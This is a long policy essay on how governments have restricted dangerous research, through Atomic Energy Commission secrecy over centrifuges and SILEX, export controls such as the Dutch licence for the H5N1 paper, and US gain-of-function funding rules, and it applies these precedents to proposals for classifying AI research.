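By 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors were far ahead of the private companies working on centrifuges, and its staff proposed to cut off the companies' access to government data. The companies could continue on their own under a new regulation, Part 26, which would require permission to pass on "Private Restricted Data." The staff also considered forbidding private people to share or receive centrifuge data at all, but dropped the idea because it would raise too sharply the question of whether the government was taking property without paying for it.

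Part 26 never took effect. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted in 1965 that the Atomic Energy Act covered private findings. He thought Congress would have said so if it had intended something so drastic, and he noted that one key provision protected only data received through activities the Act authorised. The Commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, conceded that the argument had substantial merit, but replied that Congress in 1946 had been determined to guard the secret of the bomb and that the definition covered "all data". The Justice Department eventually accepted a version without criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile" and the scheme unconstitutional. The Commission shelved Part 26 in 1969 after several more drafts.

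According to Quist, the Commission asked four firms with access permits to stop their centrifuge research in the mid-to-late 1960s, and they complied. The firms might have won in court, but refusing would have been risky because companies in the nuclear business depended on the Commission for contracts, licences and information.

Union Carbide and Garrett continued to develop centrifuges, and in 1977 President Carter chose Union Carbide's design for a large plant in Ohio. The government abandoned that project in 1985 because demand for enriched uranium was falling, the world had too much enrichment capacity, and a laser process looked promising. Waters does not list secrecy among the reasons. Secrecy had, however, moved the work from companies that chose their own projects to companies that worked for the government.

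At least for those four firms, the regime failed to restrict sharing while still allowing the research. Officials could tolerate private research while the companies needed government data and had to accept conditions to get it. Once the companies could make progress without it, officials no longer believed a rule on sharing would be enough, particularly since they weren't sure it was legal. The Commission's position made things worse, because it was regulating firms that competed with its own programme. The government may have been right that centrifuges were dangerous, but it was a poor judge of whether its rivals should continue.

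### Fusion pellets and SILEX

Two later cases went better for the private developers. In 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, told the Commission that it was studying how to set off small fusion reactions by firing lasers at fuel pellets. The work could have helped weapon designers, so it counted as born secret. With Part 26 shelved, the Commission went back to a type of contract it had used in the 1950s, under which no money changes hands. The company accepts the security rules as terms of the contract, so nobody has to settle whether the law would have bound it without one.

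The Commission's lawyers had earlier criticized such contracts because the government would negotiate each one separately, with no published standard to ensure that it treated companies alike. They also thought it odd to govern by asking people to sign agreements. Still, the contracts let research continue that a ban might have stopped, and some of the secrecy was temporary. Keith Brueckner, a physicist associated with KMS, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in 1970. The Commission had the application kept secret for four years and then released it. The Patent Office kept refusing the patent because it considered the pellets a weapon, until a court overruled it in 1980. By then the Energy Department had taken Brueckner's side.

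The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of enriching uranium. It fell under an exception to the born-secret rule, by which the Commission had allowed open research on new separation methods until they showed "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of nuclear material. The Energy Department had also narrowed its own discretion in 1998 by issuing rules that let only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and required them to do so personally and in writing.

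On 26 June 2001 the Secretary did this for the first time, for certain information about SILEX. The two governments had already signed an agreement on sharing and protecting the technology. Development continued, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed an American company, Global Laser Enrichment, to build a commercial SILEX plant in North Carolina. The company never built it, mainly, it seems, because the market for enriched uranium had collapsed.

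Secrecy changed this project but did not end it, and the outcome likely differed from the centrifuge's for several reasons. The developer wanted an American customer and expected to need American permission. The government had by then left enrichment to a privatised company, so it had less reason to protect a programme of its own. The government also waited until the process looked practical, then had a named official take responsibility for the decision. Secrecy may even have helped the developer by keeping competitors from reading about the process.

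In all these cases the government had leverage beyond the secrecy law. A company can't enrich uranium commercially without a licence, and nearly all buyers of enrichment technology need licences too. The cases show that nuclear companies will accept secrecy as a condition of doing business, but they are much weaker evidence of how companies that don't depend on the government would behave.

### What secrecy costs the work

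Critics say that secret research repeats work, escapes outside criticism and hides far more than it needs to. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, provides evidence of repeated work. The Naval Research Laboratory had been developing a way of enriching uranium by heat. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, knew about the laboratory's pilot plant by December 1942, but the project did not adopt the method until 1944. Meanwhile, the Navy's scientists asked what the Manhattan Project was doing and apparently got no answer.

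There was also a safety alarm at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, where staff handled solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one place. The chemist Harold Urey told senators in 1945 that the staff learned of the problem only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. But a Y-12 veteran told Quist that the engineers knew of the hazard and had designed for it, and that later measurements showed the original equipment was safe. The visitor did persuade them to increase the safety margin.

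In both episodes, the restrictions limited what groups of cleared people could share with each other. Groves insisted on strict compartments, partly for security and partly because he thought scientists who saw the whole project would be "frittering from one thing to another". A secret programme could let its members talk to one another much more freely than he did, but each of them could then give away more.

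Weak outside review is harder to fix, because it results from the barrier that keeps out people without clearance. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman who added his own views to the 1980 House report, described two cases in which government scientists criticised the Energy Department's secrecy decisions. In 1979, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn complaining that the department was misusing classification. The department classified the letter, then released it one day before a congressional hearing on the subject. When two scientists at Livermore wrote to their university's regents about declassifying fusion research, the department classified that letter too. The letters may have contained real secrets, but outsiders could not check, and the officials who decided to classify them were the ones being criticised.

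The born-secret rule also makes overclassification likely, because information stays secret unless someone acts to release it. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York bar committee, told Congress that the Commission faced an "almost impossible burden" in proving that a release would do no harm. He thought secrecy was holding back a nuclear power industry. J. G. Beckerley, who ran classification at the Commission, agreed with part of this, and said it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other countries were publishing. Ordinary classification is also prone to this problem. The Air Force once faced a bill of around $650,000 to destroy scrap radar-absorbing tiles because the tiles were classified. It declassified them in 1970, but an order keeping the patent application secret stayed in force for more than four years afterward.

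Defenders answer that secrecy makes some work possible. Without restrictions, a project may not happen at all, or may go ahead without the scientists. The National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists, compartmentalized its own work in 1940 to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. Its secretary later thought the strict compartments had been unnecessary but had made the armed services more willing to share their secrets in the early days. Defenders can also point to reforms. Congress relaxed the test for release in 1954, and the Energy Department's 1998 rules directed officials to declassify information when they had significant doubt about the need for secrecy, although Quist questions whether the Act allows this.

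The department defended born secret more broadly in 1980, telling the House committee that the rule remained vital because nuclear weapons might spread to more countries and to terrorists. That risk is a strong reason to protect weapon designs but not to classify a letter to a senator, and the department offered little evidence that it could reliably distinguish between them.

### Proposals to classify AI research

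In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how American law might apply this system to AI. Under their approach, developers would need government approval to release a model, and agencies could classify research that would help someone build a dangerous one. Publishing classified AI findings would then carry much the same penalties as publishing other secrets. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, so controlling only the chips or only the algorithms would leave a gap.

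Mark and Scher find no existing law that would allow this. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authority from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance, and AI is surely one. The Defense Production Act, which some officials have used for AI, is meant to secure supplies, not to keep research secret. Mark and Scher therefore want a new statute with exemptions from the usual rulemaking procedures, because an agency that needs months to revise a definition would always be regulating outdated methods. They also expect courts to treat classifying research as a prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify.

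As evidence that the nuclear version worked, they note that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, nine states have them, and no terrorist group is widely reported to have one. They acknowledge that the success may be indirect, and treaties and fear of retaliation could explain it as easily as the scarcity of plutonium.

Mark and Scher conclude that monitoring compliance would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" without a robust classification scheme. It might be nearly as difficult with one. A secret about training AI is easier to use than a secret about bombs, because the computers it requires are sold commercially. And when the nuclear system began, almost everyone who knew the secrets was already inside a government project, whereas AI researchers work for competing private companies and in universities around the world, and much of what they know is already published.

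In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue more narrowly that, under existing law, a chatbot's explanation of how to build a nuclear weapon may be Restricted Data, even if the model derived it from public sources. They rely on *United States v. The Progressive*, the 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, even though its writer had compiled it without access to secret documents. They think the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be born secret if users could extract such information from them. A developer that hosts its model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data.

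Their reading follows the definition's wording, but the history of Part 26 makes it less secure than it looks. Barrett questioned whether the Act covers private findings at all. Congress never settled that question, which would arise for a private company's model. The 1998 rule also requires a written decision by one of the department's two most senior officials before privately generated information becomes classified. The argument applies only to nuclear information, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but posed no nuclear weapons risk would fall outside the Act.

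If a court accepted that a set of weights was Restricted Data, the developer would have made something its own staff may not possess, the situation Quist described. Most of the engineers who trained the model and the people who run the data centre would lack clearances. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and offer testing before any such ruling. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

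### What a cleared AI laboratory would have to change

An AI company that wanted to work under the existing rules would first need a sponsor. A defence contract would cover a particular project, but not obviously the company's own research. To cover that research, either Congress would have to create a permit like the nuclear access permit, or the company could sign a no-money contract like the ones the Commission used in the KMS period. The no-money contract would be quicker than legislation, but it would raise the old worry about fairness, since each laboratory would negotiate its own terms with officials who might favour one over another.

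Staffing would be the most painful change. AI laboratories recruit from all over the world, and anyone who isn't a US citizen would generally have to leave the classified work. The company could split into an open side and a closed side, but the closed side would presumably have the most interesting problems. Foreign investors would face scrutiny, and some might have to give up board seats or votes. Former employees would have to keep the secrets permanently, in an industry where researchers often move to competitors and take their ideas with them. The Commission met this problem in 1963, when its staff noticed that many of the engineers developing sensitive commercial devices had once worked on its own classified projects.

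On the closed side, employees would see only what they needed. That suits a project that managers can divide into parts, as Groves did with the Manhattan Project. It suits AI less well if researchers have to experiment on the whole model to improve it, and Meta has said that the tightest limits on access to weights would stop development. A sensible version would keep strict security around the closed side as a whole but let each employee see a large part of the work inside it, accepting that one disloyal insider could then do more damage.

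The company would also need to decide what is secret. If only the training methods were secret, it could keep selling access to its models much as it does now, after checking that the models didn't reveal the methods. If the weights were secret too, they could run only on government-approved computers in buildings with cleared staff. Serving millions of customers this way would be expensive, though perhaps not impossible. The enrichment industry already sells a commercial product made with secret machines, but its customers can't learn how a centrifuge works by examining the uranium. An AI company's customers could ask a model enough questions to train an imitation of it on the answers.

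## Licensing the transfer: export controls on knowledge

A company subject to export controls can research what it likes and sell the results at home without a government sponsor or security clearances. It needs a licence only to transfer controlled goods, software or know-how to foreigners, and officials decide whether to grant one based on what is being transferred, where it is going, and who will receive it.

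This approach makes sense because much of the danger in a dual-use technology depends on who has it. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) names fermenters, aerosol inhalation chambers and spraying systems among the equipment listed by the Australia Group, a set of governments that have coordinated their controls on biological and chemical exports since 1984. A ban on fermenters would hurt vaccine makers as much as weapons programmes, whereas a licensing officer can approve a sale to a vaccine maker and refuse one to a weapons programme.

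Licensing also spares officials some guesswork, because they assess something that already exists and is going to a named recipient. Laboratories at home, including those working on defences, can continue their research. Governments have to run such a system anyway, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to maintain effective export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

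The argument assumes that the people to worry about are foreign, since an American terrorist needs no licence to learn something from another American. It also assumes that whoever holds the technology would rather keep it than publish it. A company with a valuable design usually would, but a university scientist would usually rather publish, and most of the trouble with export controls on knowledge comes from this difference.

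### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American system for dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover "technology" and "software" as well as goods. Technology means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item, such as drawings, formulas, manuals or spoken advice. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on how the regulations classify the technology, which country it is going to, who will use it, and for what purpose.

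Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export*, sending technology out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A release doesn't require a document or file. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release*, a foreign person need only inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or hear about the technology in conversation.

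The rule treats the release as an export to the listener's country. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, this is the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer born in Iran who is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's separate arms regulations are stricter and count every citizenship the person has ever held. BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes that the deemed export rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to protected individuals such as refugees.

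Within a laboratory, export rules restrict learning how a machine works more than using it. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* advises that a foreigner in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence, but may need one to see the technology behind it. Hands-on training can also require a licence. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford, counts training as a release if it involves "use" technology for controlled equipment. Similarly, showing a foreign colleague source code, which people can read, is a deemed export, but handing over object code, which only a machine can run, is not. This distinction makes sense if the worry is that a foreign engineer will learn to build the item, but it fits AI models badly, because someone can do harm with model weights without understanding how they work.

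### The exclusion for fundamental research

If these rules covered all of science, universities would need licences for ordinary seminars. They avoid this mainly through the fundamental research exclusion, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023). Technology or software that comes out of fundamental research is not subject to the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. As in NSDD-189, the research must be of a kind whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly.

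For this exclusion, research results count as "intended to be published" when the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. A sponsor may still briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, or check that it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the researchers accept a more substantial restriction on publication, results of a controlled kind are subject to the regulations until every restriction has expired or been removed.

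The exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a company lends the team a controlled design to work from, that design remains controlled.

The regulations still treat research as intended for publication if scientists voluntarily show it to the government first, as long as they release it in line with the review "and any resulting controls". This wording dates from 2016, four years after the H5N1 dispute, in which two teams lost the exclusion by agreeing to redact their papers. It might have eased the American side of that problem, but only if "resulting controls" can include a list of approved readers, which is unclear from the text.

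A separate exemption covers unclassified technology that has been made available to the public without limits on sharing it further, whether in a journal, in a library, at an open conference or on a website. Encryption software has its own rules, which a later section covers. Since 2020, the exemption has also excluded computer files posted online that are ready to load into a machine and produce the frame of a gun. Such a file resembles model weights more closely than a scientific paper does.

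### One colleague or the whole world

So a scientist may need a licence to explain a method to a foreign colleague in the next office, but not to post the same method online for everyone, including that colleague. There are reasons for this, though it looks absurd.

Once a method is public, refusing it to one person achieves nothing, and stopping publication would mean censoring scientists, which American courts rarely allow. Private teaching may also convey more than a paper does. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that laboratory work is an effective way to get at sensitive technical information. Enemark cites research on weapons programmes that gives this some support. In that research, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that people's ability to use the knowledge they acquire depends greatly on management and organisation, which do not move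 easily from place to place. If so, a year working in a laboratory with an experienced team could be more useful to a weapons programme than a published article.

For industrial technology, the rule also needs little enforcement. A jet engine maker could escape the licensing rules by publishing its designs, but it would not, because its competitors could read them too.

Academic scientists, by contrast, want to publish anyway, so the exemption offers them a legal reward for doing what they already prefer. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous knowledge away from a few recipients, but the H5N1 researchers had more legal trouble after they agreed to withhold their methods than they would have had if they had published everything.

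In Export Law Blog's *Bird Flu Research Flies Into Export Laws, Crashes, Then Burns* (2012), the export lawyer Clif Burns asked whether a few researchers can turn sensitive material into fundamental research by releasing it. If publication isn't the test, he wanted to know what is, and who applies it. Burns thought that export controls on information led down a slippery slope, and that governments should classify anything truly sensitive. The present American regulations largely accept that lifting the restrictions also lifts the export control. This gives scientists a clear rule, but the rule doesn't depend on how dangerous the material is. Classification would at least require an official to judge the danger, but it would shut out foreign laboratories.

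### A student, a sponsor and a veto

Suppose a team at an American university is studying coatings that protect turbine blades from heat, and one of its doctoral students is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. Suppose also that the team's results would be controlled technology if the regulations applied, and that sending them to China would need a licence.

In the first version of the project, the grant leaves the team free to publish. The student can attend every meeting, read the lab notebooks, help write the paper and e-mail the results to a friend in Shanghai without anyone needing a licence. She can also operate the laboratory's controlled furnace. But if the furnace's manufacturer sends confidential drawings showing how to build one, her supervisor has to check whether a licence is needed before sharing them with her, because the drawings did not come out of the research.

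Now a company offers more money in return for the right to veto publication. The experiments stay the same, but the team is no longer free to publish, so its results come under the regulations and the supervisor needs a licence before telling the student what last week's test showed. The supervisor could tell an American student, or a Chinese student with a green card, without one. The exclusion would have survived if the company had asked only for a few weeks to check for its own trade secrets, and it will apply again if the company gives up the veto.

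The university could apply for a licence and wait. It could also try to keep the student away from the controlled part of the work, which is hard in a small group, or leave her off the project. Leaving her off could cause another problem, because LBNL, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based limits on who may join a research team. A sponsor who insists on an all-American team, perhaps to avoid export problems, can therefore cause the project to lose the exclusion.

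A mistake about such rules can be a crime. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison under the stricter arms regulations for sharing military drone technology with foreign graduate assistants. According to a reader's comment below the Export Law Blog post, his lawyers argued that he believed the material was in the public domain because it was going to be published. The government answered that the university's export officer had already told him it was controlled.

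### The Dutch licence

The Netherlands applied export controls to a scientific paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped draw up the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, writes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that the American debate about Ron Fouchier's H5N1 experiments had surprised the Dutch government, and that an export licence seemed to be the only instrument it had.

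The legal basis was a 2009 EU regulation on dual-use exports. Its control list covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology needed to develop or produce them. Its definition of export included sending technology electronically outside the EU. The regulation exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles that is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

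This is narrower than the American exclusion, which also covers applied research and depends on whether scientists are free to publish. Under the American rules, publishing a result exempts it from licensing. In the EU the purpose of the research mattered and the intention to publish did not help, so Fouchier needed a licence to publish.

The government first used its power in February 2012, when it licensed a small group of experts at the World Health Organization's meeting in Geneva to see the details under strict conditions. On 7 March the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required a permit. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) also cites a newspaper report that Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for foreign trade, thought he could prevent publication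 of the "recipe" by refusing a permit.

This came late, because *Science*, an American journal, had received the original manuscript the previous autumn, and American advisers had already read it. Fouchier now wanted to send a revision.

Fouchier refused to apply for an export license. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He planned to submit the paper anyway, reasoning that once *Science* had it, the First Amendment would protect the journal's right to publish and the Dutch government could do nothing. A ministry spokeswoman answered that the exception for basic research did not apply and that he could face up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

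The Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012) records a debate in the Dutch lower house on 19 April, in which Henk van Gerven of the Socialist Party called the licence requirement scientific censorship and asked the government to lift its ban. Bleker replied that there was no ban on publication. He said the manuscript needed a licence like any other dual-use export, and that officials would weigh health, security and scientific freedom once Fouchier applied.

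On 23 April, officials met privately with scientists and security experts in The Hague. According to *Interferences between non-proliferation and science* (Charatsis, 2016), Fouchier applied for a licence under protest the next day and received it three days later. When the Dutch government announced the licence, it said Bleker had considered, among other things, the American advisers' vote for publication and the US government's acceptance of their advice. *Science* published the paper in June.

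### The courts and "basic scientific research"

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, still wanted to establish that he had never needed a licence. The government rejected its formal objection in December 2012, and the hospital went to court.

On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland, in Haarlem, ruled for the government. Enemark sets out its reasons. The court held that preventing the spread of weapons was a priority of the regulation, so judges should read its exceptions narrowly. Fouchier argued that his methods were well known and therefore in the public domain. The court answered that he had gone beyond them by selecting and detailing the necessary genetic changes, and that *Science* would otherwise have had little interest in the paper. It also found that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research. It added that letting scientists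 settle that question themselves would undermine the state's duties under Resolution 1540.

The argument about novelty seems sound. Fouchier's position was weak because he wanted the paper to count as new enough for *Science* but familiar enough to need no licence. The argument about practical goals is less convincing. A scientist who wants to know whether a virus can spread through the air has to try to make it do so, and by the court's reasoning much of experimental biology would have a practical goal. But Fouchier had helped the government by also promoting the study as useful for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, van der Bruggen called Fouchier's position "not so coherent". Almost any virologist would have the same difficulty, because funders and biosecurity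 advisers want to hear about practical benefits, and under this definition claiming them weakens the case for the exception.

Fouchier warned that the ruling could require licences for hundreds of papers a year across the EU. He also pointed out that it would not apply to his planned work on H7N9, a bird flu virus that had killed 43 people in China that year, because the virus was not on the control list, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). Control by list has this weakness in general because officials write the list before the research happens. The list can include well-studied pathogens but miss the one that scientists are about to alter.

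Erasmus appealed, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment without deciding whether Fouchier had been right. It reasoned that he had received the licence he asked for, without conditions. He had suffered no damage apart from legal fees, so a ruling could not improve his position, and wanting guidance for future cases was not enough reason to give one. The appeal court concluded that the government should not have considered the hospital's objection and that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case.

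The ruling most likely came on 18 June 2015, the date Enemark gives. Van der Bruggen's slides give 22 June. Arms Control Law gives 15 July, the day the judgment appeared on the Dutch judiciary's website. Charatsis gives 18 July, which must be a mistake because the judgment was already online by then.

In October 2015 the Dutch government told parliament that the ruling left the export control system in place and that researchers still had to check whether they needed a licence before publishing, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (2015).

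Nobody knows whether experiments like Fouchier's are basic research under the EU rules, or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who wanted an answer would have to go to court, either before applying for a licence or after being refused one. It was also unclear what would happen if a Dutch scientist published in a Dutch journal, which is not formally an export, though foreign readers would see the article online within minutes. Conferences raise the same problem. Fouchier first announced his results in Malta, which is in the EU, but his audience could take them outside it.

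### A licence for named readers

Enemark thinks the Dutch government had too few choices. It could only refuse a licence, which would be censorship, or allow full publication. It did not know enough about the risks to be confident in either. He proposes a permit for targeted export. A scientist would first get permission to send a paper abroad for peer review. If the reviewers approved the science but officials thought publication too risky, the scientist would list the people outside the EU who needed the findings for public health, and the government would license the transfer to them.

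The licence for the Geneva meeting suggests that governments can already do something like this for a small group. Enemark's version would make it routine, and would have provided the mechanism that the American advisers wanted in 2011. It would also limit how many laboratories repeated a dangerous experiment, and so limit the chances for an accident.

But the group would not be very small. Fouchier estimated that he could have shared his findings with more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts, any of whom could forward a file. Enemark would also send the findings to the diplomats of every state in the Biological Weapons Convention, to avoid suspicion that the government was hiding a weapons programme. The treaty may make this necessary, because it requires states both to prevent transfers for weapons and to share biology as fully as possible for peaceful purposes. But it would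 give the method to every member government, including any that secretly wanted a weapon, and export controls are supposed to exclude those governments. The permit would protect much better against amateurs and careless laboratories than against states.

### When a rule about transfer decides who does the work

Export controls do not formally restrict research, but they can restrict who takes part in it, because people who work together have to talk, and talking can count as a release of controlled technology. When a project uses such technology, the government in effect decides which foreigners may join. The experiment remains legal, but it may go ahead without the person best able to do it. BIS lists universities, biochemical firms and computer companies among the typical users of deemed export licences, so this is an ordinary part of research in those fields.

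Governments also have trouble detecting the transfers they are supposed to license. A shipment of fermenters passes through customs, but an e-mail or a conversation does not. Charatsis describes a 2011 European Commission survey of 21 member states. Only a few had ever received an application to export technology in intangible form, and about half had no experience enforcing such controls. To catch violations, member states usually relied on audits after the fact, intelligence, and checks on physical goods accompanying the information. Fouchier came to the government's attention because he had described his results at a conference. A scientist who e-mailed the same results to a friend abroad would probably have gone unnoticed.

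Export controls have therefore been more reliable at permitting research than at restricting its results. Neither the American nor the Dutch rules stopped the H5N1 experiments or prevented publication of the methods. The Dutch government never refused a licence, so the case does not show whether a refusal would have kept the paper secret. That seems unlikely, because the Americans already favoured publication and an earlier version was in the United States.

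Export controls on knowledge work best when the holder has its own reasons for secrecy and the government only has to influence its choice of customers and staff. AI companies that sell hosted access are much like the maker of jet engines, since their weights are worth more if nobody else has them. A company that wants to give its weights away is more like Fouchier, and a control that exempts published material would not stop it. For companies that keep their weights, deemed exports would matter most in hiring. The burden would be lighter than under the nuclear system, because permanent residents are exempt and other foreigners can get licences. But a laboratory that recruits internationally would still need the government's permission for some of its researchers to read their colleagues' code.

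## Stopping the work itself: US gain-of-function policy from 2012 to 2026

Redaction, secrecy and export licences limit who learns a result, but they don't stop an altered virus from infecting a laboratory worker, who can then spread it outside the laboratory. Between 2012 and 2026, the US government moved in stages from managing what scientists publish about dangerous pathogens to deciding which experiments they may do with public money. In July 2026, it banned federal funding for a class of these experiments.

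### The case for leaving some experiments undone

A virus can escape through a torn glove or a mislabelled sample even if the work is never published or known outside the lab. Secrecy may even make such accidents more likely, because it keeps away outsiders who would notice sloppy practice.

Small annual risks also add up across laboratories and years. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each laboratory doing such work has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ten laboratories working for 20 years make 200 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one pandemic is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200, or about 2%. If that pandemic killed ten million people, the expected toll would be about 200,000 deaths, mostly among people who never agreed to the risk. Nobody knows the true annual risk, and much of the dispute stems from different guesses about it.

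A government also has more control before an experiment than after it. Beforehand, it can prevent a dangerous result by declining to fund the work. Afterwards, the scientists know what they did, colleagues have heard about it, and others can get an idea of what to try just from learning that something is possible. In the H5N1 dispute, the experiments were already done, and officials could do little.

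The argument for stopping the work is strongest where a safer experiment would answer the same question. When the U.S. Government (2014) paused some of this funding, it said that the merits of gain-of-function methods "must be compared ultimately to potentially safer approaches". The argument is weak for most other work that changes a microbe. Vaccine makers, for example, breed fast-growing strains that few people think could start a pandemic.

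### The virologists' reply

Wendy Barclay, a professor of infectious disease at Imperial College London, argues for doing some of this work in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*. She writes that animal viruses are jumping into people more often. Some may be ready to spread, while others would need many evolutionary steps first. If scientists trace those steps in the laboratory, health authorities can learn which changes to watch for. She accepts that engineering dangerous viruses carries risks, and wants funders and regulators to agree on global guardrails.

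Supporters also expect the research to help with vaccines and treatments. In its statement on the 2026 policy, the American Society for Microbiology adds that trained professionals already do the work under strict safety rules, and that shutting down broad areas of it would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

A ban in one country may also move the work elsewhere. American funding rules don't bind a foreign laboratory spending its own government's money, and an American agency that stops paying for an experiment loses its power to set safety conditions on it. Some work would probably stop rather than move, since high-containment laboratories are expensive, but nobody has shown how much.

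These replies are better arguments against a broad ban than against a narrow one. A rule can exempt vaccine production and the monitoring of wild strains, as the 2017 US rules did. The remaining argument is that making a pathogen more dangerous helps people prepare for it. The members of the government's biosecurity board who voted against publishing Fouchier's H5N1 paper in 2012 doubted this.

### Review, then a pause: 2012 to 2014

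The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. It required agencies to check the research they funded for work with any of 15 pathogens and toxins that might produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible. If reviewers then judged that someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm, the agency had to draw up a plan to reduce the risk.

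The plan could change the experiment, add security, or set how, when and perhaps to whom the scientists would communicate their results. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or end its funding. According to a footnote, restricting publication might trigger export controls, as had just happened with the H5N1 papers. The policy therefore covered both conduct and publication, but its stated aim was to prevent misuse of what the research produced, and it gave little attention to accidents.

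*Regulating Dangerous Research*, by Yandell, reported that the government issued two more documents in February 2013. One was a framework for HHS, the health department, to use in deciding whether to fund experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. HHS would now decide before the experiment began, as the board had urged, but only for this one virus.

The other was a draft policy for research institutions, which became final in September 2014. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, it required federally funded scientists working with the same 15 agents to alert their institutions to potential dual-use problems. The policy left the 2012 options for publication in force. The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* linked it to a recent series of incidents at American laboratories.

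Three weeks later, on 17 October, the government paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Tests on natural strains could continue unless they were likely to have the same effect. The government asked researchers who already had federal grants, or who had no federal money, to stop voluntarily. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security.

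The pause did not restrict publication, so a team that had finished its experiments could publish its results in full. Officials gave biosafety incidents as a main reason for the pause, and redacting a paper would not have prevented any of them. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who has long wanted tighter control, called it "really excellent news".

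The government expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but took more than three.

### Review before funding: 2017 and 2024

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, because HHS had adopted a system for judging proposals individually. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that scientists have made more transmissible or virulent and that are likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework excluded natural strains, surveillance and vaccine production.

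A funding agency such as NIH had to refer a proposal to a panel of specialists from across the department if it expected the work to create or use such a pathogen. The panel applied eight criteria, including that the research had no equally effective and safer alternative, that the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, and that the benefits justified the risks. A proposal that failed any criterion was not acceptable for funding. But the panel reviewed only the proposals that the agency referred, and the agency often wanted the research done.

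The framework addressed publication before a project had any results. One criterion was that the scientists would communicate their results responsibly, "in order to realize their potential benefit", and a grant could include conditions on how they did so. HHS thus treated publication mainly as the way the public would benefit from the risky research, and a project whose results nobody could safely publish would have had trouble qualifying.

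The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* combined these separate rules in May 2024. It had one category for dual-use research with listed agents and another for research that might create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Scientists, institutions and agencies would all watch for risks throughout a project. The policy widened review of the research while keeping its "free, open, and responsible" conduct and communication as a goal.

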